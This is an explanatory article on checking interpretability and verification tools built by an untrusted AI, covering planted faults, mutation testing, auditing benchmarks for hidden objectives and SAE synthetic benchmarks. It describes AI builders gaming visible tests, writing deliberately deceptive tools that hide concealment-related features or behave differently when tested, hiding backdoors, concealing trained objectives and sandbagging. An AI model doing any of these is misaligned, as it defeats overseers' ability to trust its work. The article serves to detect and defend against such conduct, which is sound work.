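# How to check interpretability and verification tools written by an AI that is not trusted

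## The problem of checking a tool whose author is not trusted

AI systems now write software that people use to examine other software, including other AI systems. They write interpretability tools, which analyze how a neural network produces its outputs, and verification tools, which check programs and proofs for mistakes. If the AI that wrote a tool was careless or had a goal that the tool's users do not share, the tool may be wrong, and the users need a way to check it without relying on the AI's claims.

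Suppose a research team asks an AI for a program that reads a language model's internal values while the model processes a text, then lists the features the model used. A feature is, roughly, a property of the text that the model represents internally, such as that the sentence is in French, a quotation is still open, or the speaker is being sarcastic. The program runs without errors, and for a paragraph of a rental contract it lists "legal language", "obligations" and "sums of money". This list is plausible, but a program that ignored the model and looked only at the words could print the same one. Nobody on the team knows which features the model used, so they can't tell whether the list is correct.

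Here, "builder" means the AI that wrote the program, and "examiner" means the people who must decide whether to rely on the program, together with any software they already trust.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers call the team's difficulty the test oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct, and the problem is that one can be hard to get. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. The term is unrelated to "oracle AI", which means an AI that only answers questions.

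Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem using a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false". To know that this is right, the tester must already know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The oracle, meaning the way to tell whether an output is correct, is easy here because the calendar has a written rule, but no such rule exists for the features in a rental contract.

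The correct answer is called the ground truth. Barr and colleagues treat it as an imaginary oracle that is always right, and concede that nobody has access to it outside trivial cases. The useful exception is a case constructed on purpose, because an examiner who puts a fault into a program knows where that fault is.

Builders often deliver tests along with the tool, and the source of those tests matters a good deal. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking, for any verdict, what one would cite to defend it. One test may encode a written specification while an identical test encodes a language model's guess. They reviewed 83 studies of test oracles that involve language models, and just over half of the studies reached verdicts without any specification. If the builder derived its tests from the tool's own code, the tests treat whatever the code already does as correct. They will catch later changes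 but not faults that were there from the start, so passing them is very weak evidence that the tool was ever right.

### The tools in question

A language model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Interpretability methods try to make sense of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite those activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. One latent might respond to contract language and stay at zero on nearly all other text, so a person or program labels it "legal language". A circuit finder looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly carries out a particular task. It might return nine components as the ones that make a verb agree with its subject. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations,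 such as whether the text is in French. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, which means changing an internal value and observing the effect on the output. If the model still writes perfect French after they erase the "French" direction, it did not need what the probe found.

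Verification tools have more definite jobs. A proof checker reads a formal proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of the logic. A solver looks for values that meet given constraints. For "a whole number above 3, below 5, and even", it should return 4. With "odd" in place of "even", it should report that no solution exists. A program analyser checks code for a class of fault, such as division by zero, across all inputs and not only the ones somebody tried. A test generator proposes inputs that are likely to expose mistakes. For the leap-year function, a good one would try 1900 and 2000 and spend little effort on 2023.

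An examiner can check a verification tool's proof against exact rules. Interpretability tools are harder to check because "feature" has no agreed exact definition. The examiner has to establish what the tool's output means before anyone can test whether it is true.

### Sound, complete, and trusted for what

A tool is sound if everything it accepts or certifies is true, and complete if it accepts or finds everything it should. Barr and colleagues define both properties for test oracles. If D(a) means "the oracle accepts behaviour a" and G(a) means "a is correct", then soundness is D(a) ⇒ G(a) and completeness is G(a) ⇒ D(a). They add that a test oracle cannot in general have both.

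Soundness and completeness also apply to the feature lister. If a network is built to use exactly ten features and the tool lists eight, of which six are correct, the two false entries make the tool unsound and the four omissions make it incomplete. Neither property is useful alone, because a tool that always prints an empty list is sound and a tool that lists every possible feature is complete.

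The meaning of "soundness" also depends on what the tool certifies, which can confuse people. If an analyser's verdict is "this program never divides by zero", soundness means that it never gives this verdict to a program that does, and a sound analyser usually raises many false alarms about harmless programs. If a bug finder's verdict is "this line contains a bug", soundness means that it raises no false alarms, though it may still miss most of the bugs in the program.

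The trusted base of a check is everything that must work correctly for its result to be reliable. Suppose an examiner hides fifty faults in a program and runs a script to count how many the builder's tool found. The trusted base includes the script, the list of faults, the language the script runs in and the computer it runs on. If the builder wrote the script, the examiner also has to trust the builder, which the check was mostly meant to avoid.

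Residual trust is whatever is still assumed, rather than shown, after a tool has passed its checks. It includes the trusted base and usually much more. For example, a tool that finds forty-eight of fifty faults that an examiner hid has done well on faults the examiner could think of. Its users still have to assume, perhaps reasonably, that it will do as well on faults nobody thought of.

### How a builder can fail

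The simplest failure is an honest mistake. The builder misreads the request, or the feature lister takes its numbers from layer 11 instead of layer 12. Neighbouring layers carry similar information, so the labels still look sensible and the mistake can go unnoticed for months.

A builder can also fit the tool to the visible tests, even without ill will. If it can see the twenty texts on which the team will try the tool, it can write a program that does well on those twenty and poorly on others. A crude way is to store the answers in a table. A subtler way is to keep adjusting the program until its score goes up, without making it any better at the job the score was supposed to measure.

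The builder could also deceive deliberately, by making a tool that works properly except where a correct answer would interfere with the builder's goals. For example, the tool might list every feature correctly except the one that is active when a model conceals something from its users.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives much the same list of problems that researchers can miss when they do not look closely at AI output: accidental flaws, "reward hacking" (getting the score without doing the task), and scheming. It cites recorded cases of reward hacking.

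The distinction matters because the strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on the kind of builder. An honest error is unrelated to the examiner's choice of tests, so a decent random sample of inputs has a fair chance of exposing it. If the builder fits the tool to tests it has already seen, those tests are useless and the examiner needs new ones. With a deceptive builder, even new tests may miss the problem if the tool can detect from the input that it is being tested. The value of a pass then depends on whether the builder could have distinguished the examiner's cases from real use. The examiner usually does not know which kind of builder made the tool.

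### Why reading the code is not enough

The traditional way to check an untrusted program is to read it. This is still good advice for a single short tool, but it has had problems as a general policy for some time.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are the right measure of how much there is to read. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace.

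Reviewers outside the laboratories already seem to be giving each line of code less attention. Bodkin and colleagues counted the comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of changed code in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The researchers call this suggestive of reduced attention, and that caution seems right because a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say.

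*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Each reviewer had about twice as many proposed changes to review. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which the company had to undo or repair changes stayed flat. That is some reassurance for ordinary software, where people tend to notice bad faults. It is much less reassuring for a feature lister, because a wrong list of features does not crash anything or lead customers to complain.

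Having another AI read the code helps only partly. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, and the examiner must then also worry about whether the second AI can be trusted. Some of what matters is also outside the code. An SAE's training script may be a few hundred readable lines, but it produces a dictionary of millions of learned numbers that nobody can read.

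### Asking for checkable tools

People who can neither trust a tool's builder nor read everything it writes can still choose what to ask it for. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that humanity should generally not deploy its most powerful neural networks. Instead, the networks would discover algorithms and write them as ordinary software, together with a formal proof that the software meets a specification. Humans, with AI assistance, would keep control of the specification. The paper's rule is that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker". The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. In that scheme, a program comes with a proof of its good behaviour, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

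A less formal version appeared in an online forum post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, which uses medical advice as its example. Nobody can be very sure that a language model will never recommend homeopathy, because there are too many inputs to try. But the model could write a rule-based advice program, and people could then establish that no input makes the program recommend homeopathy, so they would not have to trust the model that wrote it. One commenter thought the same approach might yield algorithms for automating interpretability, which is close to the situation of the team with the feature lister.

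All of this depends on checking being easier than building, and the case for that is strong for formal proofs. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols and a hundred places, there are already about 10^30. Finding a valid proof may therefore be very hard, but checking one only requires going through it once. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a verifier for the Metamath proof system that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

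AI systems have also made progress in writing code with proofs that it is correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems given only a human-written specification succeeded in producing both code and proof 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, three languages with support for verification. These figures do not measure whether the specifications described the intended behavior. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a valid proof can exist for a program that always returns an empty list.

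*On Controllability of AI (2020)* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that the only systems one could prove safe in advance are fictitious ones that would need infeasible amounts of computation. He also notes that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physical theory changes. The same work quotes the intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro partly answer these doubts by arguing that computers have finitely many states, so by Gödel's completeness theorem any safety property without a proof can be violated. But this shows only that a proof exists when the property holds. It puts no useful limit on the proof's length, so the proof could be too long for anyone to find or store.

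The sceptics present their remarks as intuitions, and they are talking about a whole artificial general intelligence, which is far larger than a proof checker or a bug finder. The difficult objection for tools is that people still have to get the model to write the code without hiding backdoors they can't detect. This objection came up in the comments under *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, and the post's author conceded it. If finding a well-hidden backdoor takes as much skill as writing the tool, the examiner gains little by letting the AI write it.

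Whether a tool's result can be checked without trusting the tool depends on the kind of result. The forum post contrasts a mathematical proof, which anyone can verify without trusting the mathematician, with a chess move, which only a good chess player can judge. A solver's answer of 4 is like the proof, because the examiner can substitute 4 into the constraints and see whether they hold. A report of "no solution" is closer to the chess move, unless the solver also supplies a record that a simpler program can confirm. The list of features in the rental contract is also like the chess move, and nobody involved has the expertise to judge it.

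One way around this is to test the tool on networks with known contents. Tegmark and Omohundro include a collection of such networks among the research problems they set out. Someone uses an algorithm such as Quicksort to sort lists, trains a network on the lists and their sorted versions, and hands over only the network. The interpretability tool then has to recover the sorting algorithm or an equivalent one. But the network may have learned to sort in some other way, so the examiner, who is certain only of the training data, has to do further work to find out what is inside the network.

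## Planted faults and the share a tool misses

An examiner can test a tool by secretly planting faults in a program or network, running the tool, and counting how many of them it reports. The examiner doesn't need to understand everything in the program or network to do this. The method goes back at least to 1970, when Gerald Weinberg described a system that put random errors into a program to cure its author of overconfidence. He took the idea from an air-defence system that used it to keep radar operators alert.

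### How the procedure runs

Suppose the builder has delivered a bug finder. The examiner takes a program, writes fifty faults into one copy, and leaves a second copy unchanged. The examiner keeps the list of faults where neither the builder nor the tool can read it. The examiner also confirms that each fault makes the program give a wrong result on some input, because it isn't fair to blame a tool for missing a change that has no effect. What counts as a hit is decided in advance, since naming the right line is much harder than naming the right file.

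The tool then runs on both copies. A report that matches the list is a hit. Any other report is either a false alarm or a natural fault that was already in the program, and someone has to read the code to find out which. This is slow, but it is needed to count the false alarms. Without that count, a tool that flags every line would get a perfect score, because it would find all fifty planted faults.

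Examiners can adapt this method to other tools. They can give a proof checker invalid proofs, as the Lean Kernel Arena does, or give an SAE artificial data with known features, as SynthSAEBench does. For a tool that examines whole language models, they usually plant a behaviour by training it into the model.

### Estimating the miss rate

Suppose the tool finds all n planted faults. If it misses a share m of such faults in general, the chance of finding n in a row is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

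m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100 the bound is about 3%, so a tool that catches all 100 planted faults could still miss three in every hundred. For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. It is 26% for ten faults, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

Most tools miss some planted faults. The bug finder that found forty-eight of fifty missed 4%, but the same reasoning puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 12%.

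Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, used planted faults to estimate how many natural faults a program contains. His formula, N = nS/s, assumes that the tool finds the same share of planted and natural faults, so that s/S = n/N. Here S is the number of planted faults, s is how many of those the tool finds, n is now the number of natural faults it finds, and N is the estimated total of natural faults. If the examiner plants 50 faults and the tool finds 40 of them along with 12 natural ones, then N = 12 × 50/40 = 15, and about three natural faults remain. Even if the assumption holds, this estimate is rough, because finding 40 of 50 planted faults is compatible with a detection rate of anywhere from about 66% to 90%, which would put the total between 13 and 18.

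Both calculations assume that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find, and the counts can't show whether they are. If the tool in this example finds natural faults only half as often as planted ones, there were 30 natural faults and 18 remain, not three. Planting more faults doesn't help, because it only makes the estimated detection rate for planted faults more precise. A tool that can recognise planted faults could also report only those.

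For software, the assumption has failed badly in at least one large test. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Leek, 2022) reports running eight fuzzers, which are programs that feed many inputs to other programs to provoke failures, on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. The targets contained 50 natural bugs from public security records, and no fuzzer found any of them. With n = 0, Mills's formula would have estimated that there were no natural bugs. Leek suggests that the planted bugs may have been in different places relative to the main path that fuzzers discover through a program. Newer planting methods produce bugs that are harder to find, but still significantly easier than natural ones.

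### Mutation testing

Writing faults by hand is slow, and people tend to plant the faults they would think to look for. In mutation testing, a program plants the faults instead. It makes copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing "<" with "≤" or deleting a line. A set of tests "kills" a mutant if at least one test passes on the original and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

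For example, a builder's test generator might propose the years 1900, 2000 and 2023 for the leap-year function. If a mutant checks whether a century year is divisible by 200 instead of 400, all three tests still pass and the mutant survives. The year 2200 would kill it, so the examiner has found a test that the generator missed.

Some surviving mutants are harmless. A mutant that replaces 400 with 16 still gives the right answer for every year, because any year divisible by both 100 and 16 is also divisible by 400. No general procedure can identify all of these "equivalent mutants", so someone has to look at the survivors before concluding that the tests are inadequate.

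Mutation testing is also an easy way to examine the tests that a builder delivers with its own tool. The feature lister that reads layer 11 instead of layer 12 differs from a correct one by a single number, which is a typical mutation. If the builder's tests pass on both versions, they don't check which layer the tool reads. But small edits to existing code can't reproduce every mistake, such as when a builder misunderstands the request and writes the wrong program entirely.

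### Trojans in image classifiers

The examiner has to plant a fault in a neural network through training, because the network has no lines of code to alter. An early benchmark did this with trojans, which are associations between a particular feature of the input, called the trigger, and an unexpected output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in an image classifier by tampering with a small share of its training images. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, four were visual styles, such as elephant skin, and four were objects already in the photographs. One of the object trojans made the network label pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

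The researchers first tried sixteen attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. They gave these tools images that contained the trigger, which a real examiner would not have. Most still did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

They then tried nine synthesis tools, which produce images that push the network towards a chosen answer and so need no example of the trigger. A thousand people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people pick correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing people the output of all nine tools together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

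### Hidden objectives in language models

A language model can hold more complicated faults than an image classifier can. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained one to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that scores a model's answers during training) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. This is encouraging, but it is very weak evidence about a miss rate, because the formula above gives an upper bound of 95% even when a tool finds the only planted fault. The researchers also could not repeat the test with the same people, who by then knew the answer.

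*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh for each run. The benchmark has 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent chats with a model, usually with one additional tool, and then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers compared 13 set-ups, running each one 16 times per model.

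The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the model under study then continues as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read the model's activations did worse. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates activations partway through the network into the words they would produce if the network stopped there, gave little benefit overall. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, lowered success to 22.3% because models often reported faults they did not have.

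These scores measure the agent as well as the tool. In one case the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue to the model's hidden behaviour, which was cheating on programming tests. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. From the final score alone, an examiner can't tell whether the tool failed to find the evidence or the agent failed to use it.

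The opposite error is to credit a tool with something the agent could have found by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what a tool contributes from what asking reveals. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest weren't taught to explain it. An agent saw a model's answers to ten questions, sometimes along with a tool's output, and had to predict the model's answers to other questions. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. When it gave a false explanation or none, tools that trace how strongly each input affects the answer added three to five percentage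 points of accuracy. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

*AuditBench* is less informative about false alarms, because it counts a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones as a full success. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-alarm rate for part of the work it reports. Its tool is a small add-on, trained on hundreds of models with known plants, that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. The tool succeeds 59% of the time under *AuditBench*'s scoring, about the same as the best tool there. The researchers also tried it on two models that deliberately underperform on tests, or "sandbag", which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With the add-on, these models reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, and comparable models that do not sandbag did so in 15.8% of theirs.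 If one model in ten sandbagged, a single such report would raise the probability that a given model sandbags from 10% to only about 19%.

The researchers also applied the add-on to a copy of the model from the 2025 game. The add-on drew out 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it, but the objective behind them never appeared in the model's output.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

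Casper and colleagues conceded that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting them tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) raised a related objection for language models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Later papers report that the team compared a model's activations before and after training on a narrow set of examples, and that amplifying the average difference was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. A behaviour that arises in ordinary training may leave a much fainter trace, and the examiner may have no earlier version of the model for comparison.

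The agent's success rate depends on how the behaviours were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same fourteen behaviours in some models by training on documents that describe them, and in others by training on conversations that demonstrate them. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to stop the models from confessing. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker method, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger one. However, the researchers did not ensure that the models displayed the behaviours equally strongly, and a more obvious behaviour is easier to find.

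Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. In this field, a "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training until the models within each group showed the habit at nearly the same rate, which gave them 61 models. They made another 96 by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the outputs of one that already has the habit.

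The differences between training methods remained large. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. When the researchers had mixed the habit into the model's normal training data, which is probably closest to how a natural behaviour arises, the figure was 10.8%. No simple correction would account for these differences, because the ranking of the methods changed with the habit, the tool and the underlying model. Minder and colleagues had found that diluting the planted examples with unrelated data made behaviours harder to detect, but here it lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons and raised it in two others. The models had only about a billion parameters each, so the exact percentages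 may not carry over to larger ones.

An examiner should plant the same behaviour in several ways and report a separate miss rate for each. The highest rate is safer to rely on than the average, since nobody knows which method best imitates a natural behaviour.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that planting often damages a model's other abilities. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method and found that the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those with better general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens. These are correlations, but they are evidence against the assumption that planted behaviours are always easier to find.

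The timing of the planting matters too. Shenoy and colleagues normally use a clean model to train their add-on, then apply it to versions with planted behaviours. For two behaviours, they instead trained it on a model that already had the behaviour. The rate at which the model reported the behaviour fell from 22% to 8% in one case and from 26% to 10% in the other. This second setup is closer to a search for natural faults, which usually exist before the tool does.

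The most direct test uses behaviours that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrain a small share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour should learn it faster. The method worked on five behaviours they planted themselves and on seven *AuditBench* models, which they chose because the planted behaviour showed clearly.

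They then tested the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Retraining 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of retraining all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. The method also detected a tendency to express distress in Gemma 3 27B. It therefore worked on two natural behaviours as well as planted ones, though the examiner had to suspect each behaviour before looking for it.

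*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes another natural case. A standard stage of training made OLMo 2 7B much more likely to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The problem came from the automated process that generated the training data, and nobody had put harmful examples there on purpose.

Natural test cases are also biased, because somebody must find a behaviour before it can serve as a test. Behaviours that every current method misses are never included, so a tool's miss rate on known natural behaviours is probably too low as well.

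## Synthetic data with known features

In synthetic data the examiner invents every feature, so they can count both what a feature-finding tool misses and what it gets wrong. By contrast, an examiner who plants a behaviour in a language model still doesn't know what else the model contains. The drawback of synthetic data is that its activations are artificial, so the examiner needs separate evidence that real activations are similar.

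### Making the activations

The usual recipe follows the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. The examiner works in five steps:

1. Choose the true directions, each a vector of length 1.
2. For each sample, switch on a few features at random and give each one a strength.
3. Multiply each active direction by its strength and add up the results.
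4. Train the SAE on millions of these sums without giving it the directions.
5. Compare the dictionary it learned with the true one.

Each artificial activation is a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero for most features in any one sample), and b is an optional constant offset.

Suppose there are two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a sample has the first at strength 3 and the second at strength 2, the SAE receives only the sum, (3, 2), and has to recover the two directions from many such points. This is much harder when there are more features than dimensions, an arrangement researchers call superposition. The directions then have to overlap, so a strong feature looks like weak activity in the features it overlaps with.

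### Scoring the learned dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which determines which latents fire on a sample and how strongly, and a decoder, which stores each latent's direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) is a benchmark that uses one main score for each half.

The score for the decoder is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The examiner computes the cosine between every learned direction and every true one, ignoring the sign. A cosine of 1 means that the two lie on the same line, and 0 means that they are at right angles. A standard algorithm then pairs latents with features, one to one, so that the total is as large as possible. The score is the average over the pairs:

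MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

L is the number of latents, N is the number of true features, and wⱼ is the learned direction paired with dᵢ.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the SAE learned (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first matches the first feature exactly, so its cosine is 1. The second has a cosine of 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 with the second feature. The average is 0.9, which is high given that one of the two entries mixes both features and is about 37 degrees away from the right direction.

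MCC can also be high when an SAE misses features. Because the formula divides by the smaller of L and N, an SAE with the single latent (1, 0) would score a perfect 1 despite missing half of the features. MCC is therefore a better measure of soundness than of completeness.

For the encoder, the examiner pairs each latent with the true feature that best matches it and checks whether the two are active on the same samples. Precision is how often the feature is active when the latent is, and recall is how often the latent is active when the feature is. If the latent is active on 100 samples, the feature on 160, and both on 80, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.62 here, and the benchmark averages it over all latents.

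### SynthSAEBench and its results

According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, earlier synthetic tests typically had fewer than ten features, which switched on independently of one another. Independence simplifies the theory, and *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a data set of this kind that exactly satisfies the paper's mathematical assumptions. But real features tend to occur together, as "legal language" and "obligations" do in a rental contract.

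SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 of them are active in a typical sample. The most common features have a 40% chance of appearing, and the rarest have about a 0.05% chance. Some features tend to appear together. The benchmark also arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, to imitate how "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent can't be active together.

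The SAEs in the main comparison have only 4,096 latents, since the developers expect a real language model to contain more features than any SAE has room for. The five designs differ mainly in how they decide which latents may fire:

- A standard SAE pays a penalty for the total activity of its latents.
- BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of samples.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
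- Matryoshka requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which pushes general concepts into the early entries.
- Matching Pursuit picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next.

Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page gives the following scores for SAEs that use about 25 latents per sample. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

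| SAE design | F1 | MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

None of the designs comes close to recovering the features perfectly, although the activations contain the information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ordinary probes on the same activations with the correct labels, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The ranking of the designs depends somewhat on the settings. With about 20 latents per sample instead of 25, BatchTopK and JumpReLU rise to 0.82 and Matryoshka falls to 0.86, so an examiner should compare designs at several settings.

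Matching Pursuit reconstructs the activations best but has the worst F1. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better, but its MCC and F1 fell. The researchers conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions, using combinations of latents that add up to the right activation but don't correspond to the features that produced it.

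Reconstruction error is the easiest score for an AI to report for an SAE it has written, because it can be computed on any model without knowing the true features. An examiner who relied on that score in this table would choose the design whose latents are the least reliable guide to which features are present.

### Checking the usual quality scores

Researchers who train SAEs on real language models know that reconstruction isn't enough to judge a dictionary, so they also use other scores, many of which are collected in a suite called SAEBench. These scores are proxies for the dictionary's true quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used synthetic data to test whether the scores measure that quality reliably.

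He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using all five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. He then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with the ranking based on their true scores. A rank correlation of +1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

Sparse probing, which trains a small classifier on a few latents to detect whether a feature is present, was the best of the tests. Its correlation with MCC was between +0.48 and +0.87 on tasks involving features that the SAE had room to learn. Its correlation with F1 was weaker, and in one case negative. It also stops being informative well before an SAE is perfect. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

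Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether other categories can still be recognised. At the usual setting of ten latents, its correlation with MCC was −0.03. The correlation was higher, at +0.42, on features that the SAE was too small to have learned, where a good test should have shown no correlation.

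Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as using gender to guess profession. It switches off the latents linked to the cue and measures how much of the bias disappears. SCR scores had a correlation with MCC of +0.65 when ten latents were switched off, but −0.64 when 500 were, so at that setting better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and even with only ten latents switched off, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

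These correlations come from one synthetic model and change with the model. On three variants, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though these figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs. Tests on Gemma-2-2b, an actual language model, give better evidence that the problems are real. Chanin scored four SAEs repeatedly during their training on it. When he switched off 500 latents, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, which, taken at face value, would mean that training makes SAEs worse. He recommends that researchers avoid both tests and use a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five, though even this version had trouble separating variants of the same design.

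Synthetic data can't validate autointerp, the SAEBench score closest to the feature lister's job. In autointerp, one language model labels each latent and a second tries to predict from the label when the latent will fire. The features in SynthSAEBench are only directions, so they have no correct labels. A tool that passes every synthetic test may therefore still give correct latents the wrong labels.

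Chanin also checked autointerp by damaging an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2b. He shuffled its decoder, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. Autointerp gave the damaged and intact SAEs the same score, 0.79, and both versions of sparse probing also did not detect the damage. These tests use only the encoder. An examiner who wants to use an SAE for interventions, which rely on the decoder's directions, would need a test such as RAVEL, which checks whether changing some latents alters one fact about an entity without disturbing others. Shuffling the decoder lowered the RAVEL score from 0.70 to 0.29.

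### What a good score is worth

SynthSAEBench sets a minimum standard that a tool should meet before anyone relies on it. Its activations are sums of a few directions, as an SAE assumes, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a best-case scenario. If an SAE can't find the features in this data, there is little reason to expect it to find them in a language model. Success on the benchmark carries over to a language model only if the model's activations have a similar structure.

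The argument from failure also has a weak point, because the synthetic data could be harder than real activations in some respect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that each feature in their benchmark has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. For random directions, this overlap is roughly √(ln N / D), where N is the number of features and D the number of dimensions. It grows very slowly as N increases and shrinks much faster as D increases. In a model with 6,000 dimensions or more, it would be below 0.1 even with ten trillion features. An SAE that performs poorly because of the benchmark's overlap might do better in a large model, so an examiner should repeat a failed test with less overlap before rejecting the tool.

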